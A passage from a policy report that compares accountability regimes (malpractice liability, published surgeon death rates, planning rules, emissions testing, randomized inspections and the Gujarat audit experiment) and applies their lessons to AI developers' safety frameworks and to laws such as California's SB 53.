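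In an earlier version of the study, these injuries rose by 10% to 15% compared with 26 states that did not adopt caps in those years, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship. Deaths did not visibly rise. The increase in injuries was gradual and included both kinds that often lead to lawsuits and kinds that seldom do. Black told Relias Media, a healthcare publisher, that people are less careful when they are less liable and that hospitals may also invest less in safety. He added that doctors might attempt riskier procedures after a cap, which could increase injuries even if nobody became less careful.

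The evidence has other weaknesses. The injury counts come from billing records, which miss many injuries, and some other change in the five states could have caused the increase. Zabinski and Black's published version also makes a narrower claim, that certain non-fatal injuries rose.

The effect of caps is a little surprising, because few errors cost a doctor money. Only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims receives no payment, so roughly one negligent injury in 60 leads to a payment. Insurers usually make that payment, and they seldom base a doctor's premium on the doctor's own record. But insurance doesn't cover the stress, lost time and damage to reputation that a lawsuit brings. Insurers must also report most payments to a national data bank that hospitals can consult.

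The military study and the study of damage caps can both be right. Frakes and Gruber relied on measures such as deaths and readmissions, and Zabinski and Black found no clear increase in deaths either. The military comparison would also miss precautions that protect everyone in a hospital. A base hospital treats service members alongside relatives who can sue, so it still has a legal reason to prevent infections, and its precautions protect the service members too. A damage cap weakens that reason for every patient in the state.

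### Why most studies find no effect

Most researchers who looked for an effect of liability on the quality of care found none. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published since 1990.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies | No association with liability | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
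| Deaths, outside childbirth care | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable hospital stays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial on the review, Sage and Underhill (2020) accepted this conclusion but explained why the studies might understate the effect.

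In 21 of the 37 studies, the measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance, all of which can rise because doctors are careless. If careless doctors attract more lawsuits and lawsuits make doctors more careful, the two effects could cancel out in the data. Studies of changes in the law are less prone to this problem, but many of the changes were subtle, and doctors often don't know the law in their own state. Mello and colleagues pooled these studies with the rest, which may have made an effect harder to see.

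Lawsuits are also a noisy signal of negligence. Many negligently injured patients never sue, while some patients sue without good grounds. Sage and Underhill argue that liability won't improve doctors' behaviour unless they believe that good care will keep them out of court. A doctor who thinks lawsuits are random has more reason to collect paperwork than to change how they practise.

Courtemanche and Garuccio's newer review covers more than 100 findings. They conclude that caps on non-economic damages reduce some kinds of treatment without clearly worsening patients' health, and they take this as evidence of defensive medicine. For diagnostic tests, where the military effect was largest, the evidence from caps was mixed. Two studies outside childbirth, one by Zabinski and Black and one by Cotet, did find harm after caps. Cotet found more deaths from medical and surgical complications.

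Courtemanche and Garuccio acknowledge that a study may find no effect either because there is none or because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one. They also note that most of the older studies don't correct for a recently discovered bias in comparisons of states that change their laws at different times. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported their research, and hospitals stand to gain from damage caps, though Courtemanche and Garuccio say the views are their own. The safest reading of both reviews is that modest changes in liability have had small effects on care, and that large benefits and a complete absence of deterrence are both unlikely.

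### Changing the standard instead of the penalty

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, proposed another reason for the weak results. They argued that researchers had measured how much pressure liability puts on doctors without asking what it pressures them to do. American courts have generally judged doctors by the customary practice of other doctors, so a larger penalty for departing from custom does little to improve the custom itself.

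To illustrate their model, suppose a precaution costs 40 and its benefit to a patient is 100 × s, where s is the severity of the illness from 0 to 1 and patients are spread evenly along the scale. Well-informed doctors take the precaution when its benefit exceeds 40, which is true for the sickest 60% of patients. Doctors in one region wrongly believe that the benefit is only 50 × s, so they take the precaution for only the sickest 20%.

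A court that applies local custom will find no fault with the doctors in that region. Doubling damages gives them no reason to change, except perhaps fear that the court will misjudge the custom. But if the court holds them to the practice of better-informed doctors elsewhere, they have a legal reason to take the precaution for another 40% of patients.

Between 1977 and 2005, about 16 US states stopped judging doctors by local practice and adopted a national standard. The new rule demanded more of doctors in states where care had been worse than average, and arguably less in states where it had been better. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) estimates the effects of both kinds of change and compares them with the effects of damage caps.

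| Measure of harm | National standard, where care had been worse | National standard, where care had been better | Cap on damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −7% | +5% | +1% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | −42% | −1% | −0.5% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −33% | +5% | −8% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −33% | +12% | −5% |

The table converts the study's logarithmic estimates into percentages. Frakes and Jena read the logarithms directly as percentages, so their figures for the large changes are higher, up to 54.5% for avoidable hospital stays. All four measures clearly improved after standards were raised. The study found no comparable worsening after standards were lowered, since most of those estimates could be due to chance. Damage caps also made little difference. Even at the pessimistic end of the estimates, a cap raised none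 of the four measures by more than about 7%.

Frakes and Jena found no sign that states with poor care had begun to catch up before the law changed, which makes it less likely that those states would have improved anyway. When the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, the improvements stayed about as large, but two of the four (deaths and injuries to mothers) were no longer statistically clear. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) were more cautious, writing only that quality "may improve" when the law sets a higher standard.

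Malpractice law, like other negligence law, combines process and outcome accountability. A damage cap reduces the damages owed for a bad outcome, whereas a national standard changes the process that courts expect. Frakes and Jena compare the cap to a lower speeding fine and the new standard to a different speed limit. In their data, changing the standard mattered much more than capping damages.

That is a reason to consider carefully what a process rule requires. A court that judged AI developers by industry custom could repeat the weakness of the local standard. But the medical result depended on doctors in other states already using a better practice, and regulators of a new technology may not yet have one to adopt.

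### Published death rates and the choice of patients

Publishing how many of each surgeon's patients die holds surgeons accountable for outcomes more directly than malpractice suits, which deal with one injury at a time. New York began publishing death figures for coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries, for hospitals in December 1990 and for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992.

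Publishing death rates gives surgeons a reason to choose easier patients. Suppose 2% of a surgeon's low-risk patients die, and 10% of the high-risk ones. With 80 low-risk and 20 high-risk patients, the expected number of deaths is 3.6. If the surgeon replaces ten of the high-risk patients with low-risk ones, it falls to 2.8, although the surgery is no better. New York and Pennsylvania therefore used risk adjustment, which corrects each death rate for how ill the patients were. The correction is only as accurate as the data on patients' health.

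In *Is More Information Better?* (2002; journal version 2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for signs that surgeons had become more selective. They needed a comparison group that surgeons couldn't choose, so they used older people who had had heart attacks. A heart attack is an emergency that puts nearly all survivors in hospital, whereas most bypass operations are planned. They measured how ill people were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year.

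After the scores came out, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 2.4% to 5.3% less ill by this measure, relative to those in other states, but heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses on heart attack patients, but the increase was entirely among the healthier ones. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the scores had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

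The healthier patients gained no measurable benefit from the extra operations. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, did worse. The share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one of the two main analyses, but the other showed no clear change. Hospital spending increased for both groups.

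Some patients may have benefited from being better matched to hospitals. Severely ill heart attack patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues treated teaching status as a sign of higher quality. But they judged that the harm outweighed this benefit, at least in the short run.

Earlier researchers had credited New York's scores with dramatic improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that result when they looked only at people who had a bypass, whose death rate fell by about one percentage point. They attribute the fall to the choice of healthier patients. The scores therefore improved even though the people they were supposed to protect did worse.

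Supporters of published scores can reply that better risk adjustment would solve the problem. It would certainly help, because a surgeon who gets full credit for taking a difficult case has less reason to refuse it. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why it may not be enough:

- A surgeon who examines a patient usually knows more than any database records, and can turn away people who are sicker than they look on paper.
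- If poor surgeons fall furthest behind good ones on difficult cases, they can hide the gap by avoiding those cases.
- Results for very sick patients vary more, so a few unlucky deaths can ruin the reputation of a surgeon who performs few operations, even if the adjustment is right on average.

Another solution is to score results for all patients with the disease, including those who never have surgery. A hospital can't improve that score by refusing to operate on a heart attack patient. Pennsylvania later published results for heart attack patients, and California and Wisconsin also grouped the deaths they reported by illness. Dranove and colleagues found no strong sign that the California and Wisconsin scores had changed who received treatment, and heart failure after a heart attack became slightly less common there. But this was a weak test because those states used cruder data and similar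 federal scores already existed.

Later evidence was also more favourable to publishing scores. According to Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012), Chen and Meinecke found that surgeons selected patients when scores were public, but quality also improved. A score may therefore still be useful despite selection, but because of that selection, a regulator should be wary of judging AI developers by their rate of failed safety tests if the developers can choose the tests.

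### Blame and the reporting of errors

Hospital staff can keep quiet about many smaller errors and near misses, though surgeons can't easily conceal a death. Sage and Underhill write that blame and shame lead many doctors to see malpractice claims as almost criminal accusations, which makes them less open about what went wrong. Other staff can't learn from an error they never hear about, so another patient may suffer the same one.

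Concealment also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If hospital staff record errors more freely when they have less to fear, some of the increase in recorded injuries after damage caps could come from fuller recording. A regulator has the same difficulty with near misses. In the earlier example of two firms, near misses were ten times as common at the riskier one. If that firm reported only one in ten of them and the safer firm reported them all, their records would look the same.

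Some hospitals have tried to encourage openness through communication-and-resolution programmes. The hospital promptly tells the patient what happened, offers compensation where it is due, and uses the case to improve safety. It still pays for the harm, but the patient doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. Sage and Underhill think hospitals are well placed to run such programmes because they can change how a whole ward works.

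The evidence that these programmes make care safer is weak. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors* covers 18 studies of ways to reduce claims and complaints, five of which examined communication-and-resolution programmes. Fourteen of the 18 compared results before and after a change, without a control group, so something else could have caused any improvement. Most also counted claims or complaints, which can fall even if injuries don't. Another review, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, found only 14 relevant reports on childbirth care, most with small samples.

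Aviation separates reporting from punishment more formally. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential incident reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension for it. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

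The aviation scheme gives pilots a reason to report errors that nobody else would have noticed. But the number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots become more candid. The number of legally required incident reports from AI developers would be ambiguous in the same way, especially if a report could also be used to penalise the company.

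### When liability led to better care

People were most likely to behave defensively when they bore little of the expense. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan gains some legal protection, and may earn a fee, while the patient or an insurer pays. Sage and Underhill describe a cycle in breast cancer care in which gynaecologists refer patients to radiologists for mammograms, radiologists refer them to surgeons for biopsies, and surgeons send them back to gynaecologists. Each doctor can point to a careful decision to refer. An AI company's staff could similarly commission more tests and pass the results to another committee without anyone deciding whether the model is safe enough.

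Liability worked better where the law required something specific that doctors weren't already doing. The move to a national standard gave doctors in states with poor care an example to follow, whereas a change in damages only changed the cost of being found negligent. Frakes and Jena's results are also encouraging because doctors who already gave better care mostly kept doing so even when the law required less, perhaps because they cared about their patients and reputations.

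It also matters whether liability falls on someone who can prevent the harm. Decades of research have attributed medical errors more to how hospitals are organised than to individual carelessness. Mello and colleagues, like Sage and Underhill, therefore favour making the hospital the main party liable for malpractice on its premises. A hospital can change its staffing, equipment and procedures, which a single doctor usually can't.

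Evidence from childbirth suggests that individual responsibility is still useful. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault, so a careless doctor may leave a richer hospital to pay. Many states have limited this rule so that payments match each party's share of the fault more closely. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings of better childbirth care after such limits, three of no clear effect and none of worse care. One plausible explanation is that doctors became more careful when they could no longer rely on someone else to pay for their mistakes.

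## What happened when other industries regulated processes and hired auditors

Malpractice suits begin after a doctor has hurt a patient, but regulators of factories, cars and power plants more often set rules in advance and use government inspectors or private auditors to check that companies follow them. These industries offer evidence on when process rules reduce harm and when they mostly produce paperwork. Some of the best evidence comes from cases where a lottery decided which companies would face an inspection or a stricter audit.

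### Three kinds of safety rule

Suppose a government wants factories to release less of a toxic chemical into a river. It could require every factory to install a particular filter, or it could limit how much each factory may release and let the factory choose how to meet the limit. It could also require each factory to study where its releases come from and write a plan to reduce them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, two scholars of regulation, compared these options in a 2003 article, calling them technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation.

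Technology-based and management-based rules hold a company accountable for its process, while performance-based rules hold it accountable for a result. That result is usually an intermediate one, such as the concentration of a chemical in wastewater, rather than the number of people who fall ill.

Requiring a specific technology works best when companies are similar and the regulator knows which technology is effective. Inspectors can easily see whether a filter is in place, but a company that finds a better method may not be free to use it. A performance limit gives companies that freedom, provided the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer thought management-based rules were most useful where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) gives the example of research laboratories, whose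 changing experiments produce many kinds of chemical waste. A regulator would need an enormous amount of information to write detailed rules for all of them, and the people who run each laboratory already have much of it.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), a committee of the US National Academies concluded that management-based rules can be valuable for preventing rare disasters, whose risks are complex and vary from site to site. But the regulator must be able to audit and inspect the companies, and the companies must be able to analyse their own risks.

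*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues that AI is a good candidate for management-based regulation. AI systems differ in how they work and what people use them for, and they change quickly, so a fixed rule may not prevent the harm it was written to prevent. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a hiring model from discriminating by postcode, and it could prevent the developer from checking for the problem. Coglianese and Crum still see a place for performance tests where an AI system has one narrow job. A car's braking system should pass the usual braking test whether or not it uses AI. A general-purpose model has too many uses for such a test to cover.

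Their argument explains why the other two kinds of rule fit AI badly, which is different from showing that required planning makes companies safer.

### Cars that passed the test

A performance rule works only if the test used to enforce it is reliable. For decades, regulators measured a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen put software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

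Car makers could also do well on a predictable test without breaking the law, for instance by choosing tyres and settings that suited it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between European cars' fuel use on the road and in official tests grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% by 2015. Tighter limits therefore helped drivers and the climate much less than the official figures implied.

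This is an unusually clear example of the multitask problem, since the makers improved the number that regulators measured and neglected unmeasured pollution. The European Union responded by adding road tests from 2017, which are harder to anticipate because traffic and weather vary. A regulator that judged AI models by safety tests could similarly keep some tests secret and check whether models that pass also behave well in ordinary use.

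### What required planning achieved

Massachusetts passed one of the best-known planning laws, the Toxics Use Reduction Act, in 1989. An environmental group had seemed likely to win a ban on many toxic chemicals, but industry negotiated this law with it instead. Companies must trace how toxic chemicals move through their plants, write a plan to use less of them, and have a state-authorised planner certify that the plan meets the law's criteria. They don't have to carry out the plan or reach any target.

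Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested whether planning rules for toxic chemicals produce more than paperwork by comparing plants in the 14 states that adopted them with plants elsewhere. Her data covered just over 31,000 plants. Plants that had to plan cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to take steps to create less waste, rather than treat it afterwards.

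One plausible explanation is that some managers had never looked closely at where their chemicals went, and found cheap ways to save once they had to. If so, planning rules should help most where a company has overlooked a problem it would benefit from fixing. They should help less where safety is expensive and outsiders bear the harm, which is the harder case for AI. Bennear's figures also come from plants' own reports to a federal inventory, so some of the decline could reflect changes in reporting.

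California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In that respect it is stricter than the Massachusetts law, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A Massachusetts factory could write an ambitious plan at no legal risk because it did not have to carry the plan out.

Many companies have voluntarily adopted formal environmental management systems. These systems cover much the same ground as the planning laws, with written policies, assigned responsibilities, training and internal audits. Coglianese and Nash reviewed the research and judged that, on balance, companies with such systems had better environmental results. In the United States, facilities whose systems met an international standard tended to reduce harmful air emissions more than others did. But car assembly plants with management systems polluted as much as those without. British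 sites with them kept better records and trained their workers more, but had no fewer accidents and faced as many enforcement actions.

The British result matters most for a regulator of AI because anyone who had looked only at the records and training would have thought the sites were safer. Another weakness of the favourable studies is that careful companies may be the ones that choose to adopt a system. Coglianese and Nash describe a wood products plant that found a way to recycle its waste after adopting one. Its owner, Louisiana-Pacific, had introduced the system after the government sued it for unlawful air pollution, and the lawsuit may have changed the company's behaviour more than the system did. This problem affects Bennear's study less because state law determined which plants had to plan.

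### Arguing in writing that a plant is safe

Governments have also used planning rules to prevent large accidents. In the 1980s, American chemical plants had more than a dozen accidents that could have ended like the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In 1990 Congress responded by requiring large chemical facilities to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident could happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent one.

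In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every operator produce a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the operator has identified the major hazards and controlled them. Since the 1990s, Britain has allowed an operator to run an offshore installation only if the regulator has accepted its safety case. This shifts the burden of proof from the inspector, who under ordinary rules has to find a violation, to the operator, who has to persuade the regulator that the installation is safe.

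British waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence that the safety-case rules worked. Britain also applied the rules to all its installations, so there is no comparison group. It moved offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, and the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

A safety case can also give false reassurance. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, another company had served as independent adviser, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted the result. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Those involved had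 assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as a formality. They did not reconsider after a near miss in 2004, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw a similar lesson from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. They cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that the way Japan governed nuclear power had encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". Serious safety problems persisted even though companies and officials were following the formal procedures. This judgment was made after the event and may be affected by hindsight. But the Nimrod's duct had burst before the fire, and a review that compared the safety case with recent incidents would have had to address it.

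### Random inspections

Sending inspectors to a workplace is a more direct check than reading its plans. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared each of 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California had picked at random for a safety inspection with a similar workplace in the same industry and region that inspectors had not visited.

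Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from about 8% to 40% for costs. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

California used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they had to select the comparison group themselves. A US Department of Labor review therefore rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

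Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the same team's later analysis of federal inspections, for which they did have the full list. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal regulator used lotteries to choose which of 13,251 workplaces to inspect, mostly ones with two to four times the average injury rate. Inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4% over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. The true effect may be a little larger, because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that the lotteries had not chosen.

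Each inspection cost the regulator about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries, or one for every $4,250 it spent. That is cheap even if the real effect is half as large, though the figure excludes what employers spent on improvements. The federal trial gives a better estimate of the effect because it was larger and fully randomised. Its results suggest that inspections make dangerous workplaces somewhat safer, and that the earlier figure of 9.4% may have been partly due to chance.

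### The Gujarat audit experiment

Governments often can't afford to inspect everyone they regulate. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat oversaw about 20,000 industrial plants, and in 1996 the state's High Court ordered the more polluting ones to hire private auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

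Under the court's safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. By the late 2000s, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

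Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly placed about half of them under new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
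- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

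Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made backchecks at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives the share of soot and dust readings from boiler chimneys that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| Audit system | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Backcheck readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

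Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Plants knew when the auditors were coming and may have run cleaner that day, which could explain some of the gap but not why so many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. The backchecks also found more plants far below the limit than the auditors did, as one would expect if auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

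Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced this to about 5%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. Better auditors joining the experiment therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

The new system reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, plants under it polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, which makes the result for air look firmer than it was. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty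 plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took strong action against plants unless they were far over the limit, so honest audits gave the other plants little reason to clean up. When its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

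### Which reforms mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The fourth, pay for accuracy, came later, and its timing gives some indication of its importance. When it began, auditors' pollution readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new system, and only at those plants. But auditors had already reported higher readings there in the first year, when their fee didn't depend on accuracy.

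The accuracy pay also seems too small to have worked by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who did the work properly spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit than one who didn't. The highest fee was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest, so the average auditor would still have made more money in the short run by faking the readings. Auditors probably also cared about keeping their certificates and getting assignments the following year, and a backcheck could put both at risk.

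There is tentative evidence that re-checking auditors' measurements helps even if the company still pays the auditors. After auditors had their measurements re-checked at one plant under the old system, they reported more accurately at other plants under that system. Under the court's original safeguards, auditors could lose their certificates, but they had little reason to fear this because nobody was repeating their measurements.

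Financial auditing is a larger test of re-checking. American companies choose and pay their own auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect those auditors and punish poor work, but it let companies keep choosing and paying them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it declined.

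The board's inspectors could examine foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, except where governments such as China's kept them out. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors who were open to inspection with those who weren't. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, and all three measures of audit quality are indirect. Still, the results are consistent with those from Gujarat, where auditors did better work when someone else might check it.

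Who pays matters in finance too. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose. Public inspection may limit this bias without removing its cause.

An honest audit report is also useful only if someone acts on it. Before the experiment, Gujarat's manufacturers went to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator had never done anything with the reports. The High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the regulator to act on the audit findings, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The regulator had considered the reports too unreliable to use, which left auditors with no reason to make them accurate. In 2015,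 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither officials nor companies could influence the choice.

Duflo and colleagues roughly estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, although they stress that the figures depend on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years. If it had run longer, auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers who checked them.

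Gujarat's system would need changes to suit an industry with a handful of large companies. An auditor can sample a textile plant's waste water in a day, but learning how a complicated company works takes much longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years in such cases. Random assignment would also achieve little if only two or three audit firms could do the work competently. The backchecks were possible because a second engineer could take the same measurement at the same pipe and compare it with a legal limit. An outside body could repeat an AI developer's safety tests, but it would have no comparable way to measure whether the developer had tested for the right dangers.

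## How AI developers' safety frameworks have worked so far

For now, AI developers mostly decide for themselves which dangers to test for and set out their choices in safety frameworks. Anthropic has had one since September 2023, OpenAI since December 2023 and Google DeepMind since May 2024. Like the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, this arrangement leaves the planning to the companies, which know their own operations best. Events in 2026 gave some evidence of whether the plans restrain the companies and cover the right risks.

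### From threshold to release

All three developers follow the same basic sequence. They describe a dangerous ability, test whether a new model has it, add safeguards if it does or might, and then decide whether to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for a model's hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

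Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that measure proxies for the danger. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, the company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached it, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also consults experts and testers who try to misuse the model. A staff Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

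Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a margin of safety through "alert thresholds", which should give warning that a model could reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google plans a response, usually more safeguards. But it may instead change the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. If a model does reach a critical level, staff must write a safety case, as the operators of British oil platforms do.

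Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on fixed tests and more on written argument. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns the automation of research (for now, AI research). A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9).

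Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
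| Date of framework | July 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
| Thresholds for hacking ability | None | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by staff | An unnamed "governance function" |
| If a rival has weaker safeguards | May justify going ahead, with approval from the board and the trust | May justify looser requirements | May count as a reason that a release adds little risk |

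Most exceptions come from flexible wording in the frameworks. Google can skip the usual assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Anthropic can depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report if it tracks and reports any noteworthy departure. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* drew attention to the clause on rivals that OpenAI added in 2025.

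Each company's reasoning about rivals makes sense by itself. If a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, a second one may add little risk. But if two companies are each about to release such a model, and each expects the other to leave out an expensive safeguard, both could leave it out, even though either would have installed it if it were alone in the market.

### What the law adds

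California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, holds developers accountable for breaking their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

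| | Duties about process | Duties after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new frontier model | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York | Publish a safety framework | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Write a framework, assess a model's risks before release and keep the assessment up to date | Report serious incidents and reassess the model if they undermine the case for its safety |

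The duties in the last column depend on an outcome, but they mainly require the developer to file a report, not pay compensation. These laws therefore hold developers accountable mostly for process.

The effect of incident-reporting duties depends on what counts as an incident. California's definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the EU's duty also depends on one definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and has not said whether it told EU officials about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that governments disagree about key definitions.

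It also matters which document the law enforces. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. Separating legal commitments from voluntary ones lets a company make ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine. But regulators may then be unable to enforce the promises that attract the most public attention.

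### A $1 million fine

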